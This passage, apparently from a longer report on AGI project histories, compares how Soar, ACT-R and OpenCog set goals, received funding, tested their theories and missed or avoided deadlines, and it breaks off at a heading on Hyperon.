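Soar's learning matters for a safety-first design because a proof about the original rules does not cover the ones Soar adds later, even though a person can read them all. Ganeriwala and colleagues left this kind of learning out of their verification work. A learned rule also preserves any flaw in the reasoning that produced it. In 1987, Newell and colleagues listed recovery from over-general rules as an unsolved problem. Thirty-five years later, Laird reported that a complete rewrite of chunking produced rules faithful to the reasoning in the subgoal and no more general than that reasoning justified.

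### What the founders promised

The 1987 paper opens with three requirements. Soar was to work on the full range of tasks, from routine ones to extremely difficult open-ended problems. It was to use every problem-solving method and representation that those tasks need, and to learn about all aspects of the tasks and its own performance. Newell and colleagues said that Soar met these requirements only in part. It could not yet plan deliberately, pick up new tasks by itself, invent new ways to represent a problem or interact with an outside environment. They expected that most of the missing abilities would not need a major extension of the architecture. But they wrote that they could not be sure the design was complete or stable until Soar had them all.

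In his 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell extended the ambition to psychology. He proposed that a single set of mechanisms underlies all human thinking and used Soar as an example of such a theory, though he recognised that Soar fell short in many ways.

The opening and conclusion of the 1987 paper give no date for Soar to meet its requirements, and neither do Laird's accounts of the 1990 book. The project's website still says only that the developers "intend ultimately" to support everything a general intelligent agent needs. Laird expected human-level AI to come from "a long path of small incremental discoveries and ideas", and thought one or two great breakthroughs were unlikely to produce it. He wrote this in a draft book chapter attached to *Research in Architectural Approaches to the Integration of Empirical, Analytic, and Episodic* (Laird, 2005), a report to a military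 funder.

None of these statements gives a date for reaching general intelligence, so Soar's slippage can't be measured. Laird did set deadlines for ordinary engineering. The 2005 report gives July of that year as the deadline for a new programming environment and a new interface. Merging two versions of the software had turned out to need much more work than the team expected, according to the same report.

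### Four additions that no early schedule would have included

*Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2008) counts eight major versions of Soar between 1982 and 2007, with the fourth already in use by 1986. Researchers then connected Soar to robots and a flight simulator, which forced them to change how it keeps its internal picture consistent with the outside world. They also rewrote it in C, which made it about 20 times faster. Within a few years, Soar had thus gained one of the abilities it lacked in 1987, interaction with an outside environment.

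Throughout this period the group kept two hypotheses from the 1987 paper, that rules should hold all long-term knowledge and that chunking is the general way to learn. In 2002 the group began to give up both.

| Addition | What it does | Research under way | In the released system | On the 1987 lists of missing abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Adjusts numerical preferences for operators according to reward | From 2002 | By 2010 | No |
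| Episodic memory | Keeps snapshots of past situations | By 2004 | By 2010 | No |
| Semantic memory | Keeps facts separately from rules | By 2005 | By 2010 | In part: learning facts from the environment |
| Visual imagery | Lets an agent move and inspect imagined objects | By 2007 | After 2010, and standard by 2022 | No |

The 2010 entries rely on *30th Soar workshop*, a visitor's informal report. It describes the first three as recent additions and imagery as not yet released. Lathrop and Laird had described the imagery work in 2007 in *Towards Incorporating Visual Imagery into a Cognitive Architecture*. The dates are rough, but they suggest that each addition took several years to get from research to users.

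Newell and colleagues foresaw that Soar would need more kinds of learning, but not that these would require separate mechanisms. Laird explained in 2008 why chunking was not enough. To store a fact through chunking, an agent had to interrupt its task and deliberately cause an impasse, and it could then retrieve the fact only with an exactly matching cue. Reinforcement learning has to adjust existing rules after every decision, but chunking only adds rules, and only after an impasse.

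A careful schedule written in 1987 would have left out at least three of these four components, because nobody yet knew that Soar needed them. Integrating them also took time. By 2008 each addition had run alongside the older parts of Soar, but no single system ran them all. In 2022 semantic memory still had no automatic way to learn.

Formal specification also came late, and a safety-first project would need it much earlier. In the early 1990s the developers wrote a mathematical specification of Soar, but no computer could run it, so they could not check that the software matched it. In 2005, when Soar was more than twenty years old, they reported that they had just started on one that a computer could run.

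### Simulated pilots and a company

Soar's largest application, TacAir-Soar, began in 1992. It simulates the pilots of military aircraft in training exercises, so that an exercise does not need a person in every cockpit. It has more than 8,000 rules. According to Laird, it could fly all the US tactical missions for fixed-wing aircraft in simulation, and a companion system did the same for helicopters. The simulated pilots flew without human control, adapted when the mission or the chain of command changed, and talked in standard military language.

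The US military used these pilots in large-scale exercises. Laird's accounts give no scores, so they show that the pilots were useful enough to take part but not how well they flew. In 2022, 25 years after the main development of TacAir-Soar and its helicopter counterpart ended, he still described them as the largest Soar systems ever built. They contain a great deal of knowledge about one profession. For a Soar agent in another profession, someone would have to write most of the knowledge from scratch or find a way for the agent to learn it.

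Members of the Michigan project also spun off a company, Soar Technology, to build simulations. The company developed an improved interface to Soar, at first as proprietary software, and later agreed to donate it to the open-source version. The commercial work therefore contributed an engineering tool to the research, but no progress on the missing abilities.

### Military money and the end of BICA

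The US military has paid for Soar from the start. A second printing of the 1987 paper, *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987), acknowledges support from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, and the Office of Naval Research. The Air Force monitored some of the contracts. The private Sloan Foundation gave partial support, and the National Institutes of Health provided some computing. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded Laird's 2022 overview, and the Soar website acknowledges support from that office, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research.

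These sponsors did not always pay for research on general intelligence. The title of the DARPA project that Laird reported on in 2005 refers to combining different kinds of learning, but the project's stated goal was to make Soar easier to use, and most of the report covers bug fixes, a debugger, a manual and a tutorial. A commenter on the workshop report, who had studied Soar 18 years earlier, said the military wanted an easier-to-use AI more than a smarter one. The commenter gave no evidence, but the description fits the DARPA project.

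DARPA's Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures programme (BICA) was much more ambitious. Allbright (2005), in *DARPA Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures Program*, reproduced part of the announcement, in which the agency said that traditional AI had fallen short of versatile, integrated intelligence. Its eventual aim was to build computer models that would approach human performance in a wide range of situations. Randall O'Reilly, a researcher on the programme, says in Neurology Reviews' *Artificial Intelligence Merges With Neuroscience* that the long-term goal was "to finally solve the artificial intelligence problem", and that DARPA had realised that traditional symbolic approaches would not achieve it.

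Laird's group joined in August 2005 with a plan to add memory, learning and emotion to Soar. Towards the end of the first year it changed direction. Laird's final report to the programme, *Extending the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2007), describes this as a chance to work with the other teams on an entirely new architecture called TOSCA. The TOSCA designers started from the circuits of the brain, an approach Laird had deliberately avoided in his 2005 chapter because he thought the mind's larger-scale regularities were enough. The final report calls the TOSCA design incomplete in many details.

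DARPA never paid for anything beyond the planning phase. Coughlin (2007), in *A quiet death for bold project to map the mind*, reported that the agency had set aside about $9.5 million for that phase. The next phase, building and testing the designs, would have cost $50 million to $100 million over five years. DARPA's programme manager confirmed to Coughlin that the agency would not pursue it, and a spokeswoman cited "changing priorities". Five months later, *No robot left behind?* (2007), in the trade publication Route Fifty, wrongly described the second phase as under way, perhaps because DARPA's website had still been inviting proposals in March.

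Michigan's part in BICA counts as a pivot under the audit questions. When the new programme arrived, the group turned from extending Soar to a design closer to the programme's theme, though it kept working on computer models of emotion throughout. The money ran out before anyone could build the new design. The group then went back to Soar, and Laird's 2008 paper describes the memories and emotions he had first proposed to DARPA.

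### What happens when a goal has no date

Soar has no finishing date, so nobody can show that it is late, and a funder has no schedule for judging whether the last five years brought general intelligence much closer. Laird conceded in 2005 that progress was also hard to measure, because when an application works, it is difficult to separate the architecture's contribution from the programmer's.

The missing date probably helped Soar survive. Each sponsor could pay for something it would see within a few years, such as a simulated pilot or a better debugger, and Laird never had to explain missing a promised date for a thinking machine. This is an inference from the pattern of grants, since no sponsor has said why it kept paying. The protection seems limited, because DARPA stopped BICA before it could miss a deadline for human-level performance, and O'Reilly admitted to Coughlin that progress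 would have been hard to gauge. People who ask for $50 million need to show what the money will buy, while Soar could continue on smaller grants from several offices.

Laird was right not to invent a finishing date. Lenat's dates did not make Cyc arrive sooner, and they rested on a quantity he could not measure. Critics could instead check the eleven hypotheses about how intelligence works that Soar's founders listed. The developers now say they have revisited the principle behind several of these hypotheses, which was to use as few separate mechanisms as possible. That is a form of accountability, but a funder can learn from it only whether the theory has changed, not how much work remains. The record shows only that, at Soar's level of effort, this approach takes more than the forty-four years since the first version. Laird gives no total of person-years to compare with Cyc's.

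### Laird's own assessment

The nearest thing to a completion test for Soar is a scorecard in Laird's 2022 overview. It lists nine abilities from Newell's 1990 book and six that Laird added. He rated Soar "yes" on eight of the fifteen, "partial" on five and "no" on two. The two missing abilities were a sense of itself and a stock of common sense, which Cyc's staff had by then spent decades working on.

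Newell rated Soar on the first nine in 1990, giving six a "yes" and three a "no". By 2022, two of the three, using language and living in a social community, had risen to "partial", while the sense of self was still a "no". Learning from experience had dropped from "yes" to "partial" because Laird applied a stricter standard.

Laird was cautious about his own scores. He wrote that an optimist would put Soar well past halfway, but that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". He gave two explanations. First, a few successful examples of an ability do not show that it works across all the tasks an agent might meet, so a harsher judge would change many of the "yes" ratings to "partial". Second, and more important in his view, Soar cannot start with its architecture and some initial knowledge and become capable at a broad range of tasks on its own.

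Laird's best counterexample is Rosie, a Soar agent under development since 2011 that learns new tasks from instructions in restricted English. A person can teach it the rules of a game, including what "captured" means in that game, and it has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way. It has also learned to patrol and deliver things as a mobile robot. This is real progress on the 1987 problem of picking up new tasks. But Laird says Rosie does not get very far without a person closely guiding it and cannot form new abstract concepts on its own.

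Since then his group has turned to language models, which already have much of the everyday knowledge that Soar lacks. A 2024 paper by Kirk, Wray, Lindes and Laird, listed on the Soar website, is about extracting better knowledge from these models for an agent that is learning a task. In 2025 the group applied design patterns from cognitive architectures to agents built on language models. A design pattern is a reusable arrangement, such as proposing several options before committing to one, and developers can adopt it without using Soar. The group has also published on what an agent should do when its constraints conflict, for instance when it cannot obey one instruction without breaking another. A safety-first architecture would have to solve that problem too, even if its rules were readable, because two clear rules can still require incompatible actions.

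## ACT-R: a model of the human mind that found other uses

ACT-R has much the same layout as Soar, but its developers want it to behave as people do, including being slow, forgetting things and making mistakes. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, published the first version of the theory in 1976. He wanted one theory that would predict how long people take over a mental task, what they remember and where they go wrong, and was not trying to build AGI. His group could check these predictions in a laboratory, whereas nobody could say in a given year how much closer Cyc had come to learning by reading.

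### Modules, buffers and rules

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes ACT-R as a set of specialised modules that work side by side. Separate modules identify objects in view, move the hands, retrieve facts from memory and keep track of the current goal. Each passes information through a buffer, a small store that holds a single item called a chunk (unrelated to Soar's chunking). A central set of production rules coordinates the modules but responds only to what is in the buffers. Although ACT-R's memory may hold thousands of facts, the rules can use only the one it has just retrieved.

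A simple model of adding 8 and 4 needs two rules:

1. The goal buffer holds "add 8 and 4". A rule matches this goal and asks the memory module for a fact about 8 + 4.
2. The memory module finds "8 + 4 = 12" and puts it in its buffer.
3. Another rule matches the goal and the retrieved fact, and tells the hand module to type 12.

Each rule takes about 50 milliseconds. The architecture also assigns times to remembering and to moving a finger, so the model predicts a total time that researchers can compare with people's response times. With practice, ACT-R can merge the two rules into one that goes straight from the goal to typing 12. When several rules match, it picks the one with the best estimated balance of success and effort. The estimates include random noise, so it sometimes picks a worse rule.

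ACT-R allows only one rule to fire at a time, a claim that experiments could disprove. In one experiment, people named the pitch of a tone aloud and pressed a key to show where something had appeared on a screen. Naming the pitch took 445 milliseconds alone and 456 when people did both tasks at once, while pressing the key took 279 and 283. ACT-R can explain why the tasks barely interfered, because the two rules seldom need to fire at the same moment. For well-practised tasks that use different senses and muscles, it allows a delay of up to 50 milliseconds, but it cannot predict no delay at all. Other researchers who studied such tasks closely put the largest delay at 20 to 40 milliseconds. Anderson and his co-authors conceded that ACT-R might need direct links between modules that bypass the rules.

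### How a memory fades

ACT-R gives every fact in memory an activation, a number that determines how likely the system is to recall the fact and how quickly. The equation is:

```
A = ln(t1^-0.5 + t2^-0.5 + ...) + (W1*S1 + W2*S2 + ...)
```

The first part reflects past use. Each *t* is the number of seconds since one of the person's encounters with the fact, so recent and frequent use both raise activation. The second part reflects the current situation. Each *W* is the attention given to a cue, and each *S* is the strength of the link from that cue to the fact.

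Suppose someone read "A hippie was in the park" 100 seconds ago and again 25 seconds ago. The two readings contribute 0.1 and 0.2, and the natural logarithm of 0.3 is about -1.20. The cues "hippie" and "park" each get half the attention. If the reader knows nothing else about either, a typical link strength is 2, so together the cues add 2. Activation is therefore 0.80. Two further equations turn this into predictions:

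```
chance of recall = 1 / (1 + e^(-(A - threshold)/0.4))
time to recall   = 0.35 * e^(threshold - A) seconds
```

Researchers set the threshold to suit the experiment. With a threshold of -1, and assuming the reader does not think about the sentence again, the results are:

| Time since the last reading | Activation | Chance of recall | Time to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 0.80 | 99% | 0.06 seconds |
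| About 10 minutes | -0.55 | 75% | 0.22 seconds |
| About 1 hour | -1.41 | 26% | Usually no recall |

If the reader has learned three facts about the hippie and three about the park, each link weakens from 2 to about 0.9. Recall after 25 seconds then takes three times as long, a slowdown called the fan effect.

Peter Pirolli and Anderson tested this part of the theory in 1985 by having people practise recognising such sentences for ten days. The later ACT-R equations closely reproduced the pattern of recognition times, with a correlation of 0.986. The modellers fitted two numbers to these data, but these only rescale the predictions and do not affect the correlation. The threshold is a weaker point because, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, it has varied substantially from model to model, which makes new results easier to fit after the fact.

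### From ACT to ACT-R

The 1976 theory, ACT, combined production rules with an earlier theory of memory so that one system could, in principle, account for all sorts of thinking. Anderson then worked on how activation might operate in the brain and how people learn new rules, which led to ACT*, which he published in 1983.

ACT-R, the 1993 successor to ACT*, kept only part of it. In *Cognitive Tutors*, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) still relied on ACT*'s distinction between facts and rules and its account of how practice strengthens both. But they reported that ACT-R had abandoned other ACT* ideas about rule learning and was in many ways simpler. The "R" stands for "rational". According to *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), an outsider's account, the idea is that if evolution has adapted human memory and decision-making to their environment, a theorist can rule out many mechanisms that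 would work badly there.

By 1998 Anderson and his collaborator Christian Lebiere believed they had achieved a goal dating from the early 1970s. They had wanted a theory as precise as the mathematical models of single experiments but broad enough to capture the complexity of human thought. Leaders of long projects can rarely say that they met an early aim. But Anderson and Lebiere were judging their own work, and the aim had no deadline or numerical standard, so nobody could have shown that they were late.

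Perception and movement came later because Anderson's group had considered higher-level thinking enough to deal with. The group took most of this machinery from another architecture, EPIC, and then had to redesign ACT-R's memory and goal components to match. The 2004 paper describes the result, ACT-R 5.0, and the software has since reached version 7. As with Soar's new memories, a schedule written at the start would probably not have included this work.

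### The 2003 report card

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere graded ACT-R on twelve criteria, which they drew from lists that Newell had published in 1980 and 1990.

| Criterion | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Better | Can in principle compute anything, with humanlike lapses |
| Real-time performance | Best | Every step has a predicted duration |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Memory suits the environment, but the theory does not explain how goals serve biological needs |
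| Vast knowledge | Mixed | No model had knowledge on a human scale |
| Dynamic behaviour | Better | Models could drive or control air traffic, but few handled interruptions |
| Combining knowledge | Mixed | Only small demonstrations of inference and analogy |
| Natural language | Worse | Models of isolated aspects |
| Consciousness | Worse | No analysis of subliminal perception or of thinking about one's own thinking |
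| Learning | Better | Strong on mental skills and lists of facts |
| Development | Worse | Scattered models of children's tasks |
| Evolution | Worst | Little to say about how the mind arose |
| Brain | Worse | Only a partial map from components to brain regions |

These grades show where ACT-R's developers thought the theory needed work, but not how close it was to completion. Anderson and Lebiere first planned to use letter grades, but during peer review they agreed to assess neural networks too. They thought it wrong to grade their own theory against a rival, so they ranked each theory's results only against its other results. Each theory had to receive one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". If ACT-R had improved equally on every criterion, its grades would have stayed the same. Laird's scorecard for Soar could record such progress, because every rating could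 become "yes".

In *Poppering the Newell Test* (2004), Niels Taatgen objected that the test stresses the areas a theory should cover instead of trying to exclude false predictions. Taatgen had himself used ACT-R to model how children learn the English past tense, including the stage at which they apply the regular ending to irregular verbs. His objection matters for ACT-R's record because researchers can keep adding successful models without finding out whether the theory would also fit behaviour that people never show.

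### Cognitive Tutors and the RAND trial

Anderson's group began building teaching programs in 1983 as a test of ACT*. If a skill consists of production rules, a program that contains the rules should be able to teach them. In geometry, one such rule is that if the goal is to prove two triangles congruent, the next step is to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent. The program follows a student's work and looks for a sequence of rules that would produce it. It does not interrupt while the student is on a correct path. If the student makes a mistake that matches one of its deliberately faulty rules, it explains the error.

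In 1995, Anderson and colleagues reported that most early evaluations had found significant gains. In the best cases, students reached at least the usual standard in a third of the time. The group had also started out wanting the programs to interact with students as private human tutors do, which it called an "ill-defined goal". It gave this goal less emphasis over the years, and concluded that the programs seemed to work better when presented as tools.

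The company Carnegie Learning developed the approach into full mathematics courses that combine textbooks with tutoring software. In 2007 the Institute of Education Sciences, part of the US Department of Education, gave the RAND Corporation just under $6 million to test the algebra course, according to its record of the grant, *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*. Sales and Pane (2017), in *The Role of Mastery Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, describe the design. RAND ran parallel experiments in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools. It grouped similar schools within each state into pairs or threes, then chose at random which would adopt the course and which would keep their existing one. Each school took part for two years. The researchers gave students an algebra test before and after the course, and estimated these effects in standard deviations,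 with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | -0.10 ± 0.2 | 0.22 ± 0.2 |
| Middle schools | -0.03 ± 0.2 | 0.19 ± 0.3 |

Only the second-year result in high schools was statistically significant. An effect of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Teachers may have needed a year to get used to the course, since the schools were the same in the second year but most of the students were new.

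The company's *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* places its courses in the government's top tier of evidence, but federal reviewers have been less enthusiastic. The What Works Clearinghouse's 2016 review, *Cognitive Tutor*, rated the algebra course's effects on algebra as mixed and found no discernible effect on general mathematics. The Clearinghouse reviewed the RAND trial again in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026). This time the trial met its standards without reservations, but the pooled results for grades 8 to 12 were not significant in either year. The course probably helps a little once a school is used to it, though the evidence is not strong. A gain of about 0.2 would be ordinary for this kind of software. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of US experiments, finds an average effect of 0.19 in journal articles.

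The trial is weaker evidence for ACT-R than for the course, because the schools received new textbooks and teacher training along with the software. The tutor estimates which skills a student has mastered and is supposed to keep the student on a topic until the estimate is high enough. But in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Sales and Pane (2018) found from the software's records that students often moved on without mastery, and that this was much more common in the second year, when the course worked better. Something other than strict mastery may therefore have produced the gain.

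RAND's results appeared about thirty years after work on the first tutors began. Even when a theory leads to a useful product, it can take decades to find out how well it works outside the laboratory.

### Who paid, and for what

The Office of Naval Research supported the 2003 report card and, with NASA, the 2004 paper. The Navy was still funding ACT-R research under a grant with a 2015 number. The Army paid for some of the work on tutors, and its research institute for the behavioural and social sciences reissued the 1995 review, *Cognitive Tutors*, in 1996.

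The acknowledgements do not include what the military sponsors expected. One of the two long examples in the 2004 paper models how a person learns to operate a complex real-world system, which would obviously interest an organisation that trains operators. The education funders were more explicit. The Institute of Education Sciences wanted to know whether the algebra course raised achievement in ordinary schools. The National Science Foundation then paid for a study of how it did so, using the software's logs, teacher surveys and test scores, according to the grant's entry on the funding database Grantome.

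None of these grants required progress towards general intelligence. Cycorp had to divide its effort between its customers' databases and Lenat's original aim, but sponsors who wanted to understand how people learn were funding ACT-R's main purpose.

### What several teams agree on

In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom, whose work spans Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma, set out a Common Model of Cognition. They agree that a humanlike mind needs perception, movement, a long-term memory for facts, and the basic cycle that Soar and ACT-R share. In the model, learning happens automatically and in small steps. The model doesn't specify how each part works, so two teams can accept it and still write very different programs.

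The consensus is still growing. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, suggested two new modules, for emotion and for assessing one's own mental state. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, turned to reasoning about one's own thinking, which Anderson and Lebiere had listed as a gap in ACT-R 22 years earlier. They propose no new module for this. An agent would reason about itself with the same rules it uses for everything else, provided that three kinds of information reach working memory:

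- reports on how each module is doing, such as whether a retrieval failed or a word feels familiar
- memories of past episodes, including the agent's own reasoning
- imagined situations, marked so that the agent does not mistake them for real ones

One example is a robot that puts leftovers in a refrigerator and shuts the door after each item. When its instructor says it should do better, the robot recalls the episode, notices that it keeps reopening the door it just closed, and learns to leave the door open until everything is stored.

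Soar already has versions of all three, while ACT-R has only parts of them. For instance, ACT-R has no built-in way to represent imagined situations, so programmers have to adopt their own conventions. The proposal also bars an agent from examining its long-term memories directly, partly for efficiency and partly because people can't. That is sensible in a theory of the human mind, but a safety-first architecture might need the agent, or at least an outside program, to be able to check all the agent's rules.

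The teams' agreement is some evidence that the broad layout is sound, but they did not reach it independently. They have borrowed from each other for decades, and Rosenbloom helped found Soar. The agreement also covers the easier part of the problem, since the Common Model does not supply the everyday knowledge that Cyc was meant to provide.

### Whether regular tests explain the steadier record

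ACT-R's developers have broken fewer promises than Cyc's, partly because they tested the theory regularly. A laboratory experiment can expose a fault within the period of one grant, and the developers can then repair the faulty part, as they did with rule learning after ACT*. The theory also became easier to use. In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere reported that undergraduates were building models that predicted people's response times without adjusting any numbers to fit the data.

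But Soar has lasted almost as long without comparable tests. ACT-R also had no deadline, which may explain its survival better than its developers' measurements do. Its researchers chose which tasks to model, so their long run of successes does not show how much of the mind remains unexplained. As of 2003, nobody had used ACT-R to model deductive reasoning, and its models worked with small stores of knowledge. The developers are still adding basic abilities fifty years after the first version.

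A safety-first project could borrow ACT-R's frequent testing, for example by trying to prove one property of one component each year, so that its funder would learn early if a component did not work. Unlike a partial theory of memory, which is useful to psychologists, a partly verified AI system may not be safe to switch on, so the project would still need a completion criterion for the whole system.

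## OpenCog: a dated roadmap to human-level AI by 2021

OpenCog is an open-source project to build AGI, launched in 2008 by Ben Goertzel and his colleagues. About three years later they published a schedule that put full human-level AGI in 2019–2021 and a system that improves its own code in 2021–2023. Soar and ACT-R never had such dates, and Lenat gave his in papers and interviews over several decades. The OpenCog team put all of its dates in one short document, so its record is easier to check.

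OpenCog did not reach human level by 2021. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) conceded that the version they were building lacked many aspects of intelligence found in an ordinary one-year-old child. OpenCog grew out of two of Goertzel's earlier commercial systems, Webmind (1997–2001) and Novamente (from 2001), and its developers have since replaced it with a rewrite called Hyperon.

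### One graph and several kinds of reasoning

Goertzel recalled that Lenat's method of entering by hand all the knowledge a humanlike mind needs had "seemed absurd" to him. He wanted a system that would learn most of what it knew from experience, in a virtual world or a robot's body.

The design centres on a knowledge store called the AtomSpace, a graph in which nodes stand for things or ideas and links stand for the relations between them. A link can join several nodes and can also point to another link, so "Bob believes that the ball is red" can be a link from Bob to the link that connects the ball with redness. The developers call both nodes and links Atoms.

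Each Atom has a pair of numbers recording a statement's probability and the system's confidence in that estimate. Another pair records how much processor time the Atom should get and whether it is worth keeping in memory. Cyc's developers had given up on numerical certainties because people had to invent them. OpenCog's developers wanted the system to learn from experience, which could supply better numbers.

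Goertzel and Yu, in *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, a rough draft of a funding proposal from 2011, describe the programs that work on this graph. Three matter most:

- **Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN)** draws conclusions from uncertain knowledge.
- **MOSES** learns procedures by evolution. It generates many small programs, keeps those that score best and varies them.
- **Economic Attention Networks (ECAN)** divides the system's limited time and memory among its Atoms, and deletes or stores away the least valuable ones.

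Other components were to handle vision, form new concepts and run simulations of imagined events.

A simple calculation shows the kind of reasoning that PLN does. Suppose the system has learned that 80 percent of rabbits run when someone approaches, and that 90 percent of the animals that run are hard to catch. Suppose also that half of all the animals it knows run, and half are hard to catch. It follows that only 10 percent of the animals that stay put are hard to catch. The estimate for rabbits is then:

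```
0.8 * 0.9 + 0.2 * 0.1 = 0.74
```

This assumes that a running rabbit is no harder to catch than any other running animal, and that a rabbit that stays put is no harder to catch than any other animal that stays put. The system may lack evidence about whether this is true, which is one reason to store a confidence along with the probability.

Goertzel and Yu gave a task that would need all the parts. An agent that has met only people, robots and lifeless objects sees a small animal for the first time, and someone asks it to catch the animal. The design suggests a sequence like this:

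1. The vision component reports a small moving object, and the system adds Atoms for it.
2. ECAN raises the importance of related Atoms, such as those for things that move and for fences.
3. PLN reasons with those Atoms and concludes that the animal will probably run, but cannot run through a fence.
4. MOSES evolves a program for moving the agent's body. It starts with programs that drive the animal towards a fence and tests them in simulation.
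5. The system stores the program that works, and can adapt it when it meets another kind of animal.

Without such help, each method faces a combinatorial explosion. If PLN could choose among 100 inferences at every step, there would be 10 billion possible chains of five steps. If ECAN narrowed the choice to five at each step, there would be 3,125. However, ECAN could discard an inference the agent needs.

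### Why progress was hard to measure

The project's central hypothesis, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy, is that when one method gets stuck on a large problem, the others can help. He and Yu wrote that any of OpenCog's algorithms would "choke on large problems" on its own. The hypothesis is plausible, but it makes the project very hard to judge until someone joins the parts. The developers can say they expected PLN to fail on a hard problem by itself, and MOSES solving an easy one wouldn't show whether the combination would solve a hard one.

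Goertzel and Yu also rejected the usual alternative of testing the system on a specific task, because a narrow program can usually do any single task well. They preferred a varied set of tests in a virtual world, similar to the tests psychologists give young children. This is reasonable, but their yearly milestones were only examples of what the system might do. A funder could have watched the parts perform poorly for years without learning whether the design was wrong or merely incomplete. ACT-R's developers avoided this problem by testing parts of their theory in the laboratory.

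A middle course was to test the parts in pairs. If PLN and ECAN together could handle larger problems than PLN alone, that would be some evidence of synergy. OpenCog's researchers published papers on this pair in 2014 and 2016. But a good result for two parts would not show whether half a dozen could work together, and Goertzel had already seen a system struggle at that stage.

### Webmind and Novamente

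Goertzel began programming Webmind in 1997. He pictured a mind as a large population of small software agents that find patterns in the world and in one another, and he hoped to run it across many computers on the internet. According to *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), his company raised its first money in early 1998, enough for about three months. The company had 130 staff at its peak.

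The team twice believed it was nearly finished. In 1999, as the modules for reasoning, language and evolutionary learning began to work together, the team thought it was "almost there". The growing complexity then overloaded the code, and the programmers rewrote the core from scratch. By the end of 2000 they had rewritten nearly all the code and were ready to start teaching the system.

In early 2001 they completed version 0.5, the first to combine all the modules. It ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of settings that affected one another, and at that speed they could not run enough experiments to find good values for them. The company closed in April 2001, after an investor withdrew. Goertzel described the thinking machine as three-quarters finished.

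Webmind Inc. announced at the time that it had scheduled the system's completion for mid-2002 and that the system was then meant to show "true human-level intelligence". The figure of three-quarters evidently referred to the design and the code. The team had not begun to teach the system, so nobody knew how far this had brought it toward intelligence. The core staff still felt that they "had come too close to the end goal" to stop, according to the Real AI Institute, which some of them later founded.

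Many of the same people then built the Novamente Cognition Engine, which introduced the AtomSpace. According to Goertzel's later account, the engine led to research papers and some limited practical uses, especially in language and signal processing. In 2008 the company released large parts of the engine as OpenCog.

### Four schedules in three years

OpenCog's first detailed roadmap covered 2009 to 2011 in two phases. At the end of the first, a character in a virtual world would hold a simple conversation about what it saw. In the sample dialogue, a person hides a ball under a cup and a newcomer called Bob arrives. When the person asks what Bob would say about the ball's location, the character has to realise that Bob didn't see where it went. At the end of the second phase, the character would watch two people play catch and re-enact the game with toy blocks.

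These are good criteria, because an outsider could recognise success. The developers also insisted that the behaviour had to be robust and that a few rehearsed examples would not count. They thought they already had all the ingredients and "just" needed to extend, tune and integrate them. But according to the same document, the system had no language output, and the project itself was to design the precise tests.

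The OpenCog Wiki's *Roadmap*, last edited in March 2011, gives dates for five numbered versions. A demonstration in July 2011 would show a character learning in a world of blocks and using rudimentary English. The developers did not expect the live version to be very robust. A character that could play hide-and-seek would follow in March 2012, and version 1.0 on 31 December 2012. One task for version 1.0 was to integrate MOSES and PLN so that each could learn from the other's results.

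In their draft proposal, Goertzel and Yu asked for $3 million to reach the general intelligence of a three- or four-year-old child by the end of 2015. A total of $750,000 a year would fund about 15 people for four years from January 2012. Goertzel and Yu estimated that the existing code, in development since 2001, implemented roughly 40 percent of the design. The first 40 percent had therefore taken about ten years, and they allowed four for the rest. A larger team might work faster, but the remaining work included the integration that the hypothesis depended on.

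The proposal amounts to about 60 person-years of work, or 3 percent of what Cyc had used by the time Lenat died. It was a draft, marked as not yet for distribution, and its 2015 target date depended on getting the grant. Goertzel's 2023 history of the project mentions no such grant, so it would be unfair to count 2015 as a missed deadline. The draft is still good evidence of how much work he thought remained.

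The long-range roadmap on OpenCog's public website is a firmer commitment. It runs from 2011 to 2023 and comes with three caveats. First, the project depended on several funders with their own goals, so some tasks would come earlier or later than planned. Second, more money could speed up the schedule, by an amount not yet worked out. Third, the timeline might need substantial revision if the ideas behind the design were "profoundly incorrect or incomplete".

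No one published a test of the system at each date. The right-hand column below relies on what the developers planned or reported later.

| Period | Planned result | What the developers' later statements indicate |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | Robust simple conversation in a virtual world, then re-enacting a scene with blocks | In 2011 they scheduled simple conversation again, for 2011–2012 |
| 2011–2012 | "Toddler-level" virtual character; version 1.0 | In 2014 Goertzel and Yu still called architectures of this kind partly implemented and inadequately tested |
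| 2013–2014 | Complete, integrated early AGI; version 2.0 | The same 2014 assessment applies |
| 2015–2016 | Characters that learn language from people; humanoid robots working outside the laboratory | By 2023 OpenCog handled some of the memory and meaning in a robot's dialogue system |
| 2017–2018 | A scientist program running its own small laboratory; a household robot | By 2023 they reported practical uses in robot dialogue and genetics, but nothing on this scale |
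| 2019–2021 | Full human-level AGI | Around 2020 they decided to rebuild the software almost from scratch |
| 2021–2023 | Advanced self-improvement | In 2023 the new version lacked many abilities of a one-year-old |

The main target is therefore five years late so far, counting from the end of 2021. Goertzel has kept the goal of human-level AGI throughout, so the date still applies despite the change of software. The earlier entries are more useful to a forecaster because they show that the trouble began long before 2021. The developers had not robustly achieved the first and simplest goal, a conversation about objects on a table, when they published the plan for the next twelve years.

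### Hyperon

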